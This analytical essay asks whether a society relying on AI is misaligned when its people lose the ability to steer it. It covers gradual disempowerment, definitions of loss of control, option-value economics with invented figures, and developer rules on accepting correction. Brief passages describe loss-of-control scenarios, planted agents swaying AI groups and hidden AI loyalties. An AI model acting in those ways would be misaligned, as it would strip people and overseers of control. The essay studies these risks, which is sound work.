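# Irreversibility, option value and the definition of AI misalignment as loss of control

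## What it means to call a society misaligned because people can no longer steer it

In research on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI), "misalignment" usually means a fault in a single AI system, but some writers now apply the word to whole societies. They consider a society that relies heavily on AI misaligned when its people can no longer steer it together, even if every AI system in it does what its owner asked. Why losing that ability would be harmful remains open. The harm might be that people end up with worse lives, that they lose a say over their own society (which could matter however comfortable they are), or that they have no way to put things right later. Each answer suggests a different definition of misalignment, and these definitions classify some cases differently.

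The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls a single AI system misaligned when it tends to behave in ways that conflict with the intentions of its developers, its users or society. For example, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same spot in a game. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

The idea is hard to apply to a society, because nobody holds a society's goals the way a developer holds the goals of a product. Its members want different things, and they change their minds. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, adds that AI may change the wants that serve as the standard. People who deal with AI agents every day may come to accept a larger role for them and approve of arrangements they would once have rejected. Großmann also warns against inferring misalignment from bad results, since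 an aligned system can do harm by accident and a misaligned one can happen to do none. Anyone testing for misalignment therefore has to set the standard beforehand. By the same reasoning, neither a recession nor a boom shows whether a society is aligned.

Checking AI systems one at a time is also not enough. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) reports experiments on groups of AI agents, each of which passed standard safety tests and behaved acceptably when questioned alone. Under pressure to conform, the groups could settle into positions that their members rejected in isolation. An attacker could add enough planted agents to change a group's position and then withdraw them. Großmann cautions that such experiments do not establish that the agents were perfectly aligned before they interacted, but the experiments are still good evidence that tests on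 single systems can miss what a group will do.

### Gradual disempowerment

The main argument that a whole society could become misaligned in this way comes from *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025). The paper argues that the economy, the state and culture serve people tolerably well at present, partly because people deliberately influence them by voting, striking, boycotting or choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems need people. Firms need workers, and wages give ordinary people most of their influence in markets. In the United States, labour receives around 60% of national output, and consumer spending makes up around 70%. States need taxpayers, clerks and soldiers, who can refuse orders. Even a harmful ideology needs living followers, which has limited how much harm it can do. Kulveit and colleagues call the effect of this need "implicit" alignment,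 and remark that it is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

AI could remove the need for people in companies and governments. A firm that insists on human review of every decision will be slower than a rival that does not, and a government that keeps people in its army and offices may fear falling behind another that replaces them. Each replacement can make sense to whoever makes it. But as people become less necessary, their deliberate influence weakens, since a strike has no force if the employer can replace the workers overnight. The closest existing parallel in the paper is the rentier state, which lives on oil or similar revenue rather than on taxing its citizens, and so can listen to them less. A rentier state still needs human soldiers and officials, so it offers a hint of the process rather than an observed instance of it.

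Fixing a problem in one part of society can also make another part worse. Suppose a government taxes the profits of AI companies and pays every household an income. Household budgets recover, but citizens now depend on a state that no longer depends on them. If the economy, the state and culture all drift this way, Kulveit and colleagues argue, people end up "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes". This can happen without any AI system seeking power, even if each one does exactly the local job its owner set. Gradual disempowerment is this loss of human influence as AI replaces people in many small steps, without a takeover. Structural misalignment is a broader term for any condition in which economies, states and cultures that rely on AI stop producing what people want, whether or not any AI system pursues the wrong goal.

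*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes gradual scenarios, including this one, for leaving out how a society absorbs and reshapes a technology as it spreads. That objection concerns how likely the process is. The wording of *Gradual Disempowerment* supports more than one answer to the separate question of what would be bad about the process if it happened.

In a footnote, Kulveit and colleagues define alignment as "the degree to which a system satisfies what humans want", which judges a system by its results. But they describe the catastrophe as an "effectively irreversible loss of human influence", which concerns control and whether people can regain it. The version presented at a machine learning conference later that year, *Position* (2025), keeps that phrase but changes "human interests" to "human preferences" in the sentence about what societal systems are aligned with.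 The two standards differ most clearly in their milder scenario, "relative disempowerment", in which people stay rich while machines come to direct nearly all economic activity. By the footnote's definition, such a society is aligned if its members are contented and get everything they ask for. Kulveit and colleagues still count this future as an enormous loss of human potential, even if nobody's standard of living falls.

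One way to reconcile the two is to say that most people want to have a say, so taking it away leaves one of their wants unsatisfied. This works only as long as they keep wanting it, and Großmann's point about shifting wants is a reason to doubt that they would. Alternatively, influence may matter because it keeps results good, as *Gradual Disempowerment* mostly argues. But then losing influence is a cause of harm or a warning of it, and a society that lost its influence but stayed prosperous by luck would not have been harmed. Neither reading explains why it should matter so much that the loss is irreversible. It therefore remains unclear whether the harm is the bad outcomes, the loss of control, or the loss of any way back.

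### Two definitions

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Humanity as a whole has no central authority or explicit list of objectives, so at that scale the paper treats control as a collective capacity to set and reset the goals that decide what future people live in. One of its examples is the ozone layer, which began to recover after people detected the thinning and agreed to ban the chemicals responsible. Steering capacity can be defined similarly, as people's collective ability to set aims for their society, change those aims and have the changes take effect. An electorate that can vote for anything still lacks this capacity if its votes have no effect.

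Two features of this account carry over to societies. People can lose control without any AI system gaining it, for instance when a court receives more machine-made filings than it can handle. Control also always belongs to a particular person or group, so a government may gain control over its own offices while citizens lose control over the government. However, Chin and colleagues use the word very broadly, counting a missed train and a lost election as losses of control. A definition of misalignment based on their idea has to require a general inability to steer, or every society that ever existed would count as misaligned.

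Under the current-control definition, a society is misaligned whenever its people cannot steer it, even if the loss is temporary. The irreversibility-based definition also requires that they cannot realistically regain that ability. Someone who prefers the second definition can point out that a society able to recover has kept something valuable, the chance to choose again once it knows more, which economists call option value. Someone who prefers the first can reply that people with no say today are worse off today, whatever happens later. Others say the harm lies in lock-in, an event that leaves far fewer long-run outcomes likely, whether machines or people cause it.

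Official definitions of losing control over an AI system also differ on whether the loss must be hard to reverse. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), refers to humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", with no condition on how long the loss lasts. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) contrasts this wording with that of the 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report, where loss of control means that there is no clear path to regaining it. In the 2026 edition, regaining control must be "either extremely costly or impossible". All three definitions concern AI systems that end up outside anyone's control. The 2026 edition mostly sets aside what it calls passive loss of control, in which people lose control by relying too much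 on AI, though this kind is the most relevant to a whole society.

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) bases its scheme for responding to incidents on the distinction between "extremely costly" and "impossible". For a society, reversal is probably seldom strictly impossible, because a determined population could in principle go back to paper files. The reversal cost, meaning the money, time, lives or power needed to undo a step already taken, matters more in practice. A change is effectively irreversible when people could undo it in principle, but the reversal cost would be at least as large as the harm averted. This is one possible definition of the phrase, which Kulveit and colleagues use without defining, and they may have meant something else. Under this definition, even a trivial error in a tax form is effectively irreversible if its reversal cost exceeds the harm it causes,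 so irreversibility alone cannot make a loss grave.

### A country that hands its welfare law to AI

Imagine a country that has AI systems draft and administer its welfare law. One system writes and amends the rules, another assesses and pays claims, and a minister signs each new rule. Claims that used to take weeks now take minutes, errors fall, and most claimants are pleased.

Parts of this already exist. In April 2025 the cabinet of the United Arab Emirates set up an office to run an AI system for lawmaking. The system will speed up the legislative process by as much as 70%, according to the Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet*. The government's portal, UAE Legislation, describes a system for drafting, developing and implementing regulations. Gokulan's *UAE's next AI leap* reports that by November 2026 the country had enlisted 17 partners to transform half of all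 government operations with AI within two years. These statements of intent do not show how much authority officials will give up. In the United States, congressional staff draft bills with chatbots, and congressional lawyers complain that the drafts take longer to fix than to write, according to Stan's (2026) *AI-drafted bills take longer to fix than to write*. But the lawyers can still fix them. Chin and colleagues cite an administrative case in the Netherlands, where officials used AI between 2013 and 2019 to flag welfare applicants as high-risk, and thousands of families were falsely accused of fraud. This outcome was plainly bad, but the false accusations alone do not establish whether Dutch citizens had also lost the ability to steer.

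Suppose that three years after the handover, voters in the imagined country elect a majority that promised to extend the carer's allowance to people who look after a neighbour. The outcome depends on details that claimants could not have learned from their monthly payments.

Perhaps the ministry gives the drafting system its new aim, human lawyers read the amendment, and the neighbours receive their money by spring. In that case, people have delegated a great deal of work but can still steer the society, so it is not misaligned on either definition.

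Suppose instead that the amendment passes but the payments don't change. Hundreds of machine-written rules assume that a carer lives in the same household, and the administering system follows them whenever they conflict with the new rule. Officials sign revisions they can't understand. But the country still trains welfare lawyers, employs caseworkers for appeals and keeps its records in a form they can read. If 50,000 neighbours each go without €2,000 a year, the loss over ten years is €1 billion, while rebuilding a human-run office would take two years and €600 million. The loss is real, but people can afford to undo it. If this law stands in for the society at large, the current-control definition counts the society as misaligned, and the irreversibility-based definition does not.

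The same deadlock is harder to reverse in a country that dismissed its caseworkers and closed its courses in welfare law. Only the AI systems can interpret the rules, and switching them off would leave three million households without income for months. The government depends on taxes from the companies that run the systems, so voters who want a change have little to bargain with. The harm of reversal would now include lost lives and lost power, and it far exceeds the harm of a missing allowance. The loss of control is both present and permanent, so the society is misaligned under both definitions.

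In the remaining case, the neighbours get their money and the system follows the majority faithfully. But the human staff have gone, and the government has signed a contract that gives the operator the final say over all amendments in five years' time, with a penalty for leaving that no budget could bear. Voters still steer the system today, but they can no longer realistically prevent losing that control. The current-control definition does not yet apply, and whether the irreversibility-based definition does depends on what "lost" means. If it covers only losses that have already happened, the second definition includes only the permanent cases among those the first includes. If it also covers losses that are certain but still to come, each definition includes cases the other misses, and it becomes important to know how a change that people could once have undone becomes one they cannot.

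The case of the affordable repair is harder to classify if rebuilding the office costs €2 billion instead of €600 million. If the only harm is €1 billion in missing allowances, the repair costs more than the harm, so the handover is effectively irreversible, even though two years of ordinary work would undo it. If an electorate's inability to change its own welfare law is also a harm, the repair may still be worth the money, which would make the handover reversible. The irreversibility-based definition therefore cannot classify even this simple case until someone decides whether losing control is a harm in itself.

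## The view that steering matters because it keeps correction possible

People make mistakes about what to aim for as well as how to get it. On one view, steering matters because it lets people change course when they discover such mistakes. Losing control would then be harmful only because it makes mistakes permanent, including those that nobody has noticed yet.

The best-known version of this view is "Keeping our options alive", a short passage in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). The paper is mainly about existential risks, which threaten either to end intelligent life from Earth prematurely or to permanently ruin its prospects. Whether a future counts as ruined depends on what is valuable, and Bostrom thinks people may be badly confused about that. They may not even be able to imagine the best outcomes yet. If so, there is "great option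 value" in preserving, and if possible improving, their ability to recognise what is valuable and steer towards it.

Bostrom gives the example of a genie who reliably grants humanity one wish for its future. Even if everyone agreed on the wish, they might pick a future that looked best at the time but turned out to be dismal. With everyone agreed and the wish sure to be granted, the only thing that could go wrong is a mistake about aims. They would therefore have good reason to wish for something they could change later.

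### Bostrom's four requirements

Bostrom wants humanity to reach a state in which it has much more knowledge and better judgment, is much better at solving problems that need worldwide cooperation, and has much more technology and physical resources. He also wants people's values not to have become corrupted on the way. Cooperation and technology increase the number of futures people could bring about. Knowledge and judgment help them predict what each future would be like, and sound values make them more likely to want a good one.

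Steering capacity covers only part of this. It is closest to the requirement about cooperation, and it also depends on having enough technology to carry out a decision. But a society can steer very well and still lack judgment or sound values. If an electorate's every decision took effect at once, but it learned about the world only from AI systems that flattered it, its steering would work perfectly and it would probably still reach a bad outcome. Bostrom's argument therefore supports protecting people's ability to notice mistakes at least as much as their ability to act on them.

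The argument also may not require people to do the steering. Bostrom uses "humanity" to mean intelligent life that originated on Earth, which could include very different successors. If AI systems had better judgment and equally good values, the passage alone would give no reason to keep people in charge. Bostrom does count a future in which unconscious machines replace people as a failure, but his reason is that nobody would be there to enjoy it.

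Keeping options open can require technological progress. Bostrom compares humanity to a rocket in midair. If it burns just enough fuel to hover, it stays up longer but eventually crashes, so it does better to burn fuel faster and escape Earth's gravity. Similarly, a permanent halt to technological progress would close off most good futures, which Bostrom also counts as an existential catastrophe. But some technologies might be fatal if they arrive before people can cooperate well enough to control them. The passage therefore doesn't settle whether to speed AI up or slow it down.

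### The argument in four premises

Applied to steering, the argument looks like this:

1. People are probably wrong about something important, either in what they aim for or in how they pursue it.
2. They will learn more, and some of these mistakes will come to light.
3. Learning of a mistake improves the future only if someone can act on it.
4. When people lose their steering capacity for good, nobody can act on what they learn.

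On this view, people who permanently lose the ability to steer also lose whatever they would have gained by correcting their mistakes. For example, people adopted chemicals that seemed safe but thinned the ozone layer. If no government had been able to influence the manufacturers, discovering the thinning would have let people predict further damage but not prevent it.

The third premise is hard to deny. The second is a fairly safe forecast unless people come to rely on AI so heavily that they stop examining their own situation. The fourth is true only if no one else corrects the mistakes on people's behalf. An AI system might do so, but people would need some way to correct the AI if its makers had given it mistaken values.

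The argument depends mostly on its first premise. The ability to correct mistakes would have no value if people were right about everything, and it becomes more valuable the more mistaken they are. The conclusion that steering matters *chiefly* for this reason requires a strong form of the premise, in which people's mistakes are so large that correcting them outweighs everything else they get from running their own affairs.

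The philosopher William MacAskill defends something close to this strong form in *Better Futures* (2025), which advises people to assume they have almost no idea what the best achievable futures look like. Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of avoiding catastrophe this century, but the future that follows is only 10% as good as it could be. Removing the risk of catastrophe would add 20 percentage points to the chance of that mediocre future, a gain of 2% of the best possible value. Making the future as good as possible if humanity avoids catastrophe would gain 72%, or 36 times as much. These numbers are close to MacAskill's own views, but they are judgments rather than measurements. If they are roughly right, most of the possible gain comes from improving futures that many people would already call a success, and whose faults they might not notice for a long time.

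Someone can accept all four premises and still deny that correction is the main reason to care about steering. Suppose an AI system knew exactly what people would want after unlimited reflection, and gave it to them. There would be no mistakes to correct, so if steering matters only because it keeps correction possible, people would lose nothing by giving up control. Anyone who thinks they would still lose something must believe that control is valuable in itself.

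The argument fits the irreversibility-based definition of misalignment much better than the current-control definition. If people lose control and later regain it, they can still correct most of their mistakes. The harm is the delay, plus any damage that becomes permanent in the meantime. Bostrom accordingly places a temporary global tyranny outside the existential risks in his diagram of risks. He even calls a delay of several million years "brief" if a very long and good future follows.

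Few people living under such a tyranny would accept that accounting, and the argument doesn't depend on it. Someone who cares mainly about the next fifty years can use the same four premises. For that person, even a temporary loss of steering would be serious, because ten years without it would be a fifth of the time available for learning and correction.

### Proposals for keeping options open

MacAskill uses "viatopia" for a society that can guide itself towards a very good future without knowing in advance what that future is. In such a society the risk of catastrophe is low, many moral views can flourish, and people make major decisions after careful reflection. *How to Make the Future Better*, which ends the series, is published by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. It proposes practical ways to reach viatopia while many futures are still possible.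 MacAskill presents these ideas as starting points and expects many of them to prove misguided or even harmful.

Several of MacAskill's proposals are meant to prevent autocracy after AI can do most human work. A leader could build AI systems that are loyal only to that leader, hide such loyalties in systems that appear neutral, or keep the most powerful systems for a small group. MacAskill suggests requiring AI to obey the law and refuse to help with a coup, buying military AI from several suppliers, and having more than one branch of government oversee it. *Gradual Disempowerment* points out that governments currently depend on soldiers and officials who can refuse orders, and these rules would try to build a similar check into AI systems. MacAskill also wants citizens to have very capable AI advisers, and people under existing autocracies to have communication tools that are hard to censor.

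The proposals on space address a slower way of gaining dominance. A country or company that claimed the solar system's resources could outgrow all its rivals without fighting them, since the sun produces about a billion times as much energy as reaches Earth. Governments could agree now on limits that take effect only if the space economy grows to, say, 1% of Earth's. Such an agreement might be fairly easy to make while the resources are still inaccessible, but their inaccessibility also makes it hard to get governments to take the idea seriously. MacAskill thinks officials regard rapid expansion into space as vanishingly unlikely within the next few decades.

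MacAskill's third aim is to slow down an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems speed up the research that produces better AI systems. Slower progress would give people and institutions more time to make many different decisions. Governments could require safety tests for any AI used to develop AI, keep human decision-makers involved in the research, or limit how many chips and power stations anyone builds each year. Software is harder to regulate than factories, and a country that slows down may fear that a rival won't. MacAskill is hopeful mainly because an economy that doubled every six months would probably alarm leaders in both the United States and China, since it could threaten their position. They could also watch each other and respond if one side sped up.

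These aims can conflict. One way to slow the explosion safely is to give a single country or project a lead large enough to let it pause. But that would concentrate power, and even a democracy might become autocratic once it no longer needed its citizens' labour. MacAskill therefore prefers a lead held by several companies under strong safeguards, by a coalition of democracies, or by a project that includes the whole world. Because keeping one option open can easily close another, anyone trying to preserve option value has to decide which options matter most, and people who are deeply unsure of their aims will find that difficult. A more modest proposal, that major new laws should expire unless legislators renew them, largely avoids this problem.

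### Why AI developers want their models to accept correction

Two of the largest AI developers have published the reasons they give their models for accepting human oversight. In 2026 Anthropic released *Claude's Constitution*, written mainly by Askell and Carlsmith, which describes how the company wants its model Claude to think and behave. *Claude's Constitution* asks Claude to put safety above its other values, including ethics, where safety means not undermining appropriate human oversight of AI.

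Askell and Carlsmith want Claude to accept human oversight almost entirely so that people can correct mistakes. Training methods are still unreliable, they argue, so any version of Claude might have harmful values or false beliefs without knowing it, and people need to find and fix such flaws before they spread. Claude should therefore accept correction even when it is confident that it is right. Askell and Carlsmith deny that being open to oversight is more important than being good. They add that humanity need not get everything right in the transition to powerful AI, but must avoid "irrecoverable mistakes". They think they may be wrong too, and expect parts of their own document to look misguided later.

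People who hold this view limit the priority on human oversight to the current period of AI development. That makes sense if oversight exists to catch mistakes, because the need for it would decline as people found better ways to check a model's values. Someone who thought human control was valuable in itself would have less reason to expect the priority to change.

OpenAI gives a more mixed justification. In October 2026 it updated the Model Spec, its public rules for its GPT models, with a principle on supporting human oversight and correction. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), the principle belongs to the highest level of the rules, which no instruction in a conversation can override. GPT must cooperate when authorised people monitor, correct, replace or stop it, and it must not interfere with human control over future models. It may object,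 but only through legitimate channels. OpenAI explains that GPT's judgment can be wrong even when it is confident, which is the same reason Anthropic gives.

The Model Spec also gives a reason for human steering that has little to do with mistakes. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage against models that privately decide what a person "really" wants or what future society should choose. OpenAI objects that such a model "undermines human agency by substituting its own judgment". GPT may help users think through a decision, but it should not treat its prediction of their decision as one they have already made. This would apply even if the prediction were correct. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published a month later, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman again appealed to agency, freedom and humanity's control over its own future.

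Both companies argue that steering matters because it lets people correct mistakes, and OpenAI adds respect for people's own choices. Their agreement shows that the argument is influential, but it is weak evidence that the argument is right, since companies also have commercial reasons to sell models that follow instructions. Both admit that their models don't yet fully behave as the documents describe.

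There is a larger gap between these documents and structural misalignment. The documents are about whether authorised people can correct a model, and in practice many of those people work for the company that made it. Correctable models therefore preserve the option of correction mostly for people with the authority to use it. A company could keep perfect control over its models while everyone else lost their influence over the company.

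### The objection that people would not use the option

People might also keep the ability to correct their mistakes and never use it. *The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, brings together several versions of this objection. It criticises the argument that people who are unsure whether humanity's future will be good should prevent extinction for now, because extinction is final, while a surviving civilisation can still choose to end itself later.

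The essay replies that people would be least likely to end their civilisation in the futures where doing so would be most justified. Ending a civilisation for moral reasons would take careful reflection, unselfish motives and an extraordinary degree of cooperation. A society with all of these would probably not have become so terrible. The essay quotes Jan Brauner and Friederike Grosse-Holz, who argue that most of the expected harm comes from futures run by indifferent or malicious agents, such as misaligned AI, and that these agents would make worse decisions than people would today.

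Rozendal (2019), in *Extinction risk reduction has little option value*, makes the same point about Bostrom's passage. An option is usually valuable when people don't know whether they will need it and could not easily get it back. Humanity's survival meets both conditions. But an option also has to be usable, so future people must be both able and motivated to change course. If they are, Rozendal argues, the future will probably be good anyway. Rozendal allows a few exceptions, so a small amount of option value remains.

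This is a strong objection to the idea that humanity can survive now and sort everything else out later, but a weaker one to steering in general. Ending civilisation is about the most demanding choice a society could make, whereas most corrections are ordinary. Voters can extend a carer's allowance or ban a chemical without being especially wise or altruistic, as long as enough of them notice the problem and want it fixed. One reader of the essay therefore asked for a narrower title, worrying that people would remember it as an argument against keeping options open at all.

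The objection even gives some support to protecting steering. Lukas Gloor, whom the essay also quotes, expects most future suffering to come from cases in which events unexpectedly pass a point of no return (where recovery stops being realistic) and compassionate people no longer have control. Anthony DiGiovanni similarly argues that the futures with the most suffering tend to be those where ordinary human values have lost control. If they are right, survival fails to preserve the option partly because it does not guarantee steering.

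Part of the objection still applies, however, because the worst mistakes may be the ones that make people least willing to correct them. Voters in the imagined country that hands its welfare law to AI might keep every legal power they have today. But after twenty years of dealing only with the system, they might no longer think that elected politicians should write welfare rules, or might no longer hear about the people the rules fail. Großmann's point that AI may change what people want makes this more plausible.

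The usual reply is that unused options make steering less valuable but not worthless. A made-up example shows how large the reduction might be. Suppose there are 100 equally likely futures, and people make a serious mistake in 40 of them. The mistake reduces well-being by 10 units in 30 of these futures and by 100 units in the other 10, so the total loss is 1,300 units. If people can still steer, they correct 24 of the smaller mistakes and none of the larger ones, which avoids a loss of 240 units. Assuming that correcting 60% of the mistakes avoids 60% of the loss would put the benefit of steering at 780 units.

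The apparent value has fallen by more than two thirds after the objection, but the remaining 240 units are still a lot, and correcting just one of the disasters would add another 100. Whether this justifies what must be given up to keep the option depends on the break-even chance that people will use it, and on which futures someone worries about. For a person mainly concerned with extreme suffering, the disasters matter most, and the option does little about them. The option looks more valuable on MacAskill's numbers, which place most of the possible improvement in futures that are already tolerable, where people are more likely to be able and willing to make changes. Gloor, who writes for readers whose main concern is preventing suffering, still thinks that option value makes it noticeably more important to prevent extinction.

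The reply fails if people lose the will to correct small mistakes as well as large ones. This could happen if a few AI systems supplied nearly all of a society's information and advice and shared the same blind spot. The number of corrected mistakes in the example would then fall from 24 towards zero. People could still steer, but steering would have almost no value as a means of correction.

The option value argument also fails if people would use their control to make things worse. If misuse is likely enough, the option has negative value. Rozendal notes that if a small group can end humanity for good reasons, a small group can also end it for bad ones. Another reader of the essay doubts that control by thoughtful people would be enough, because many people have values that this reader finds horrifying, such as a wish for harsh punishment. This reader trusts the option value argument most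 when the options are one's own.

The correction view therefore has trouble with the country whose voters keep their powers but have lost any wish to use them. Its voters can still steer, so it is not misaligned under either definition. Yet if steering matters because it allows correction, the country has already lost most of the value of steering. A supporter of the view could also require, as Bostrom does, that people be able to recognise their mistakes, but then someone would have to judge whether contented voters are overlooking mistakes or are simply satisfied.

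## What a preserved option is worth, with a worked example

People who keep control by declining to hand a task to AI go without whatever the AI would have done for them. If steering matters mainly because it keeps correction possible, as Bostrom's argument suggests, people need some way to compare that benefit with what they give up. Economists have studied such comparisons since the 1970s, mostly for forests, dams and factories.

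In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher and, separately, Claude Henry examined the choice between preserving a piece of wild land and developing it. The usual method was to develop if the expected benefits exceeded the expected costs. Arrow, Fisher and Henry showed that this method favours development too strongly when the land cannot be restored and planners expect to learn more about its value. Only a planner who waits can use what is learned in the meantime to decide whether to develop. Arrow and Fisher called this benefit of waiting, which the usual method leaves out, quasi-option value. Michael Hanemann later interpreted it as the value of expected learning, given that the land has not yet been developed.

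The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, lists three conditions for this value to exist: uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn. If planners already knew what a forest was worth, they would learn nothing by waiting. If they could easily restore it, they could clear it now and correct the mistake later. If they could never learn more, waiting a year would leave them with the same choice and a year of lost crops. Because dislike of risk is not one of the conditions, even a planner who cares only about average results can have a reason to wait.

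Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, illustrate option value with a perennial wild relative of maize that researchers found in a remote part of Mexico. In their partly hypothetical figures, developing the plant's habitat has expected future benefits of $3.1 billion, compared with $0.76 billion for preserving it. But preservation would also let people find out whether the plant could produce a cheaper crop, and they value that option at $328 million. Development should therefore go ahead only if its immediate benefits exceed those of preservation by more than $328 million.

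Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck brought a related idea from finance to a wide audience in their 1994 book *Investment under Uncertainty*. A firm that could build a factory holds something like a financial option, because it can invest but doesn't have to. Building the factory uses up the option, so Dixit and Pindyck count the option's lost value as part of the cost of building.

### A choice about delegating to AI

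The same reasoning works for a choice about control. Suppose a country must decide whether to permanently hand a large part of its government to AI. All the numbers here are invented. They measure how much better or worse things go than if people kept control throughout, which counts as zero.

Delegating now yields 10 units in the current decade. In the next decade, there is a 0.8 probability that the AI systems serve people well, which adds 60 units. There is a 0.2 probability that they serve people badly, which brings a loss of 100 units, and nobody can then take the work back. The expected value of delegating now is 10 + (0.8 × 60) − (0.2 × 100) = 38.

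If people keep control for the current decade, they give up the 10 units. If they learn by the end of the decade how delegation would turn out, they delegate only if it would go well and otherwise keep control, so the expected value is (0.8 × 60) + (0.2 × 0) = 48. If they learn nothing, they face the same gamble a decade later. They still delegate because the gamble is favourable on average, with an expected value of (0.8 × 60) − (0.2 × 100) = 28.

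| Plan | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Delegate permanently now | 38 |
| Keep control for a decade, learn the truth, then decide | 48 |
| Keep control for a decade, learn nothing, then decide | 28 |
| Keep control forever | 0 |

Delegating is better on average than keeping control forever, so someone choosing only between those two would delegate. Waiting is better still, because it lets people avoid the one case in five where delegation goes badly.

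### Two measures of the option

Quasi-option value is how much learning adds to the value of waiting. In this example, it is 48 − 28 = 20. It is never negative, because people can always ignore what they learn and do what they would have done anyway.

The Dixit-Pindyck value is the value of the best plan when people can wait and learn, minus the value of the best plan when they must choose now or never. Here it is 48 − 38 = 10. It is smaller than the quasi-option value because it subtracts the 10 units of benefit people give up by waiting.

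Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, argued that quasi-option value and the Dixit-Pindyck option value were formally equivalent. Mensink and Requate (2005) corrected this, and Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, worked out the general relationship. In Traeger's account, quasi-option value is the value of learning if people postpone the decision, and the Dixit-Pindyck value is the net value of postponing it if people will learn.

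The two values require different decision rules. With the Dixit-Pindyck value, people should wait whenever it is above zero. The quasi-option value of 20 units must first be added to what Traeger calls the simple option value, the 28 units that being able to delegate later is worth even if people learn nothing. The total is 48, which is more than the 38 from delegating now, so people should wait. Comparing only the 20 units with the 38 would wrongly favor delegating.

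The claim that steering matters because it keeps correction possible is about the 20 units of quasi-option value. Whether to delegate now depends on the 10 units that remain after subtracting the 10 that people give up by waiting. If delegation brought 25 units in the current decade instead of 10, the quasi-option value would still be 20, but delegating now would be worth 53 and waiting only 48. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, point out that Arrow and Fisher never denied this. On their account, irreversibility reduces an action's net benefit, but the action may still be worth taking.

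### Learning that never arrives or changes nothing

The example so far assumes that people will learn the truth and act on it. Suppose instead that this happens with probability *r*, and that otherwise they delegate after a decade anyway. Keeping control is then worth 28 + 20*r*, which is more than delegating now only if *r* is greater than 0.5.

This condition is hard to meet, because *r* depends on people both noticing a problem and acting on it. If they had a 70% chance of discovering that delegation would go badly, and a 70% chance of acting on the discovery, *r* would be 0.49 and they would do slightly better to delegate at once.

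Only the bad case matters for *r*, because when delegation would go well, people end up delegating whether or not they have learned anything. A society with excellent research institutes would still gain nothing from waiting if it always ignored unwelcome findings. The objection that people would not use an option when they most need it is therefore a claim that *r* is low. In this example, the case for waiting fails if *r* is below one half.

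### Irreversibility by degrees

The example also assumed that nobody could undo the work. The OECD notes that in practice irreversibility is a matter of degree. After farmers clear an old forest, a new one may grow that looks much the same but has a different ecology.

Suppose people who delegate can undo it after a decade and learn in time whether they need to. Undoing it costs *c* and spares them the loss of 100. Delegating now is then worth 58 − 0.2*c*, as long as *c* is no more than 100.

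| Reversal cost | Delegate now | Keep control and learn |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58 | 48 |
| 25 | 53 | 48 |
| 50 | 48 | 48 |
| 75 | 43 | 48 |
| 100 or more | 38 | 48 |

If undoing delegation costs less than 50, people should delegate now and correct any mistake later. Between 50 and 100 they should wait, even though they would still choose to undo a bad delegation. At 100, undoing it costs as much as the harm it would avert, so the option to undo is worthless and delegation is effectively irreversible. A definition of misalignment based only on whether a loss is reversible would treat reversal costs of 5 and 95 alike, although people should delegate at 5 and wait at 95.

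A low reversal cost also helps only if people still notice the problem after they have delegated. With a reversal cost of 25, delegating now is worth 53 if people are certain to notice and act in either arrangement. But if delegation itself makes them less attentive or less able to change course, so that they undo a bad delegation only half the time, its value falls to 45.5 and waiting is better again. The worry behind gradual disempowerment is that the reversal cost may stay low while people become less and less likely to reverse the delegation.

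*Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1986) makes a similar distinction between technical and economic irreversibility. It may be physically possible to turn a polluting steel mill into a bowling alley, but building the mill counts as reversible only if the planner expects that converting it could ever be worthwhile. Conversely, allowing pollution that killed all the trout in a lake would still count as reversible if the planner cared much more about other things. Whether a step is irreversible therefore depends on people's values as well as on the facts.

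Fisher and Hanemann also studied temporary damage and damage that becomes permanent only after a delay. If the damage is delayed, the prospect of learning may strengthen or weaken the case for early protection, because people who don't act now may still have time to use what they learn before the damage sets in. The same is true of temporary damage if what people do while it lasts affects what happens afterwards, since they can use what they learn in the meantime. But if everything starts afresh once the damage has healed, whatever people did before, the prospect of learning always strengthens the case for early protection. In the unclear cases, they suspect that learning usually favours protection, but they think this needs checking case by case. A loss of steering that lasts twenty years might be very harmful, but option value alone does not guarantee that people should pay to prevent it.

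### Learning by waiting

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model this problem with AI in mind. Each sector of an economy can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, which they call a disaster. If it does, some of the sectors that have switched will be unable to switch back. One of their examples is secondary education, where it may be impossible to remove language models even after it becomes clear that they harm learning.

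Nobody in the model knows whether a disaster will happen, but each year without one lowers the estimated probability that the technology is dangerous. A sector should switch to the technology when its immediate gain exceeds the expected loss from being stuck with the technology in a disaster. Sectors with little potential for harm should therefore switch first, and others should follow as people become more confident that the technology is safe.

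Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate this with a 20% initial chance that the technology is dangerous. If it is, the disaster takes 20 years to arrive on average, half of the sectors using the technology cannot switch back, and the damage is between one and five times a sector's output. With their formula for updating beliefs, the 20% falls to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster and about 3% after 40. The best plan is to adopt the technology slowly at first and then faster, reaching every sector in about 40 years if the technology improves by 2.6% a year and in almost 60 years if it improves by 3.8%.

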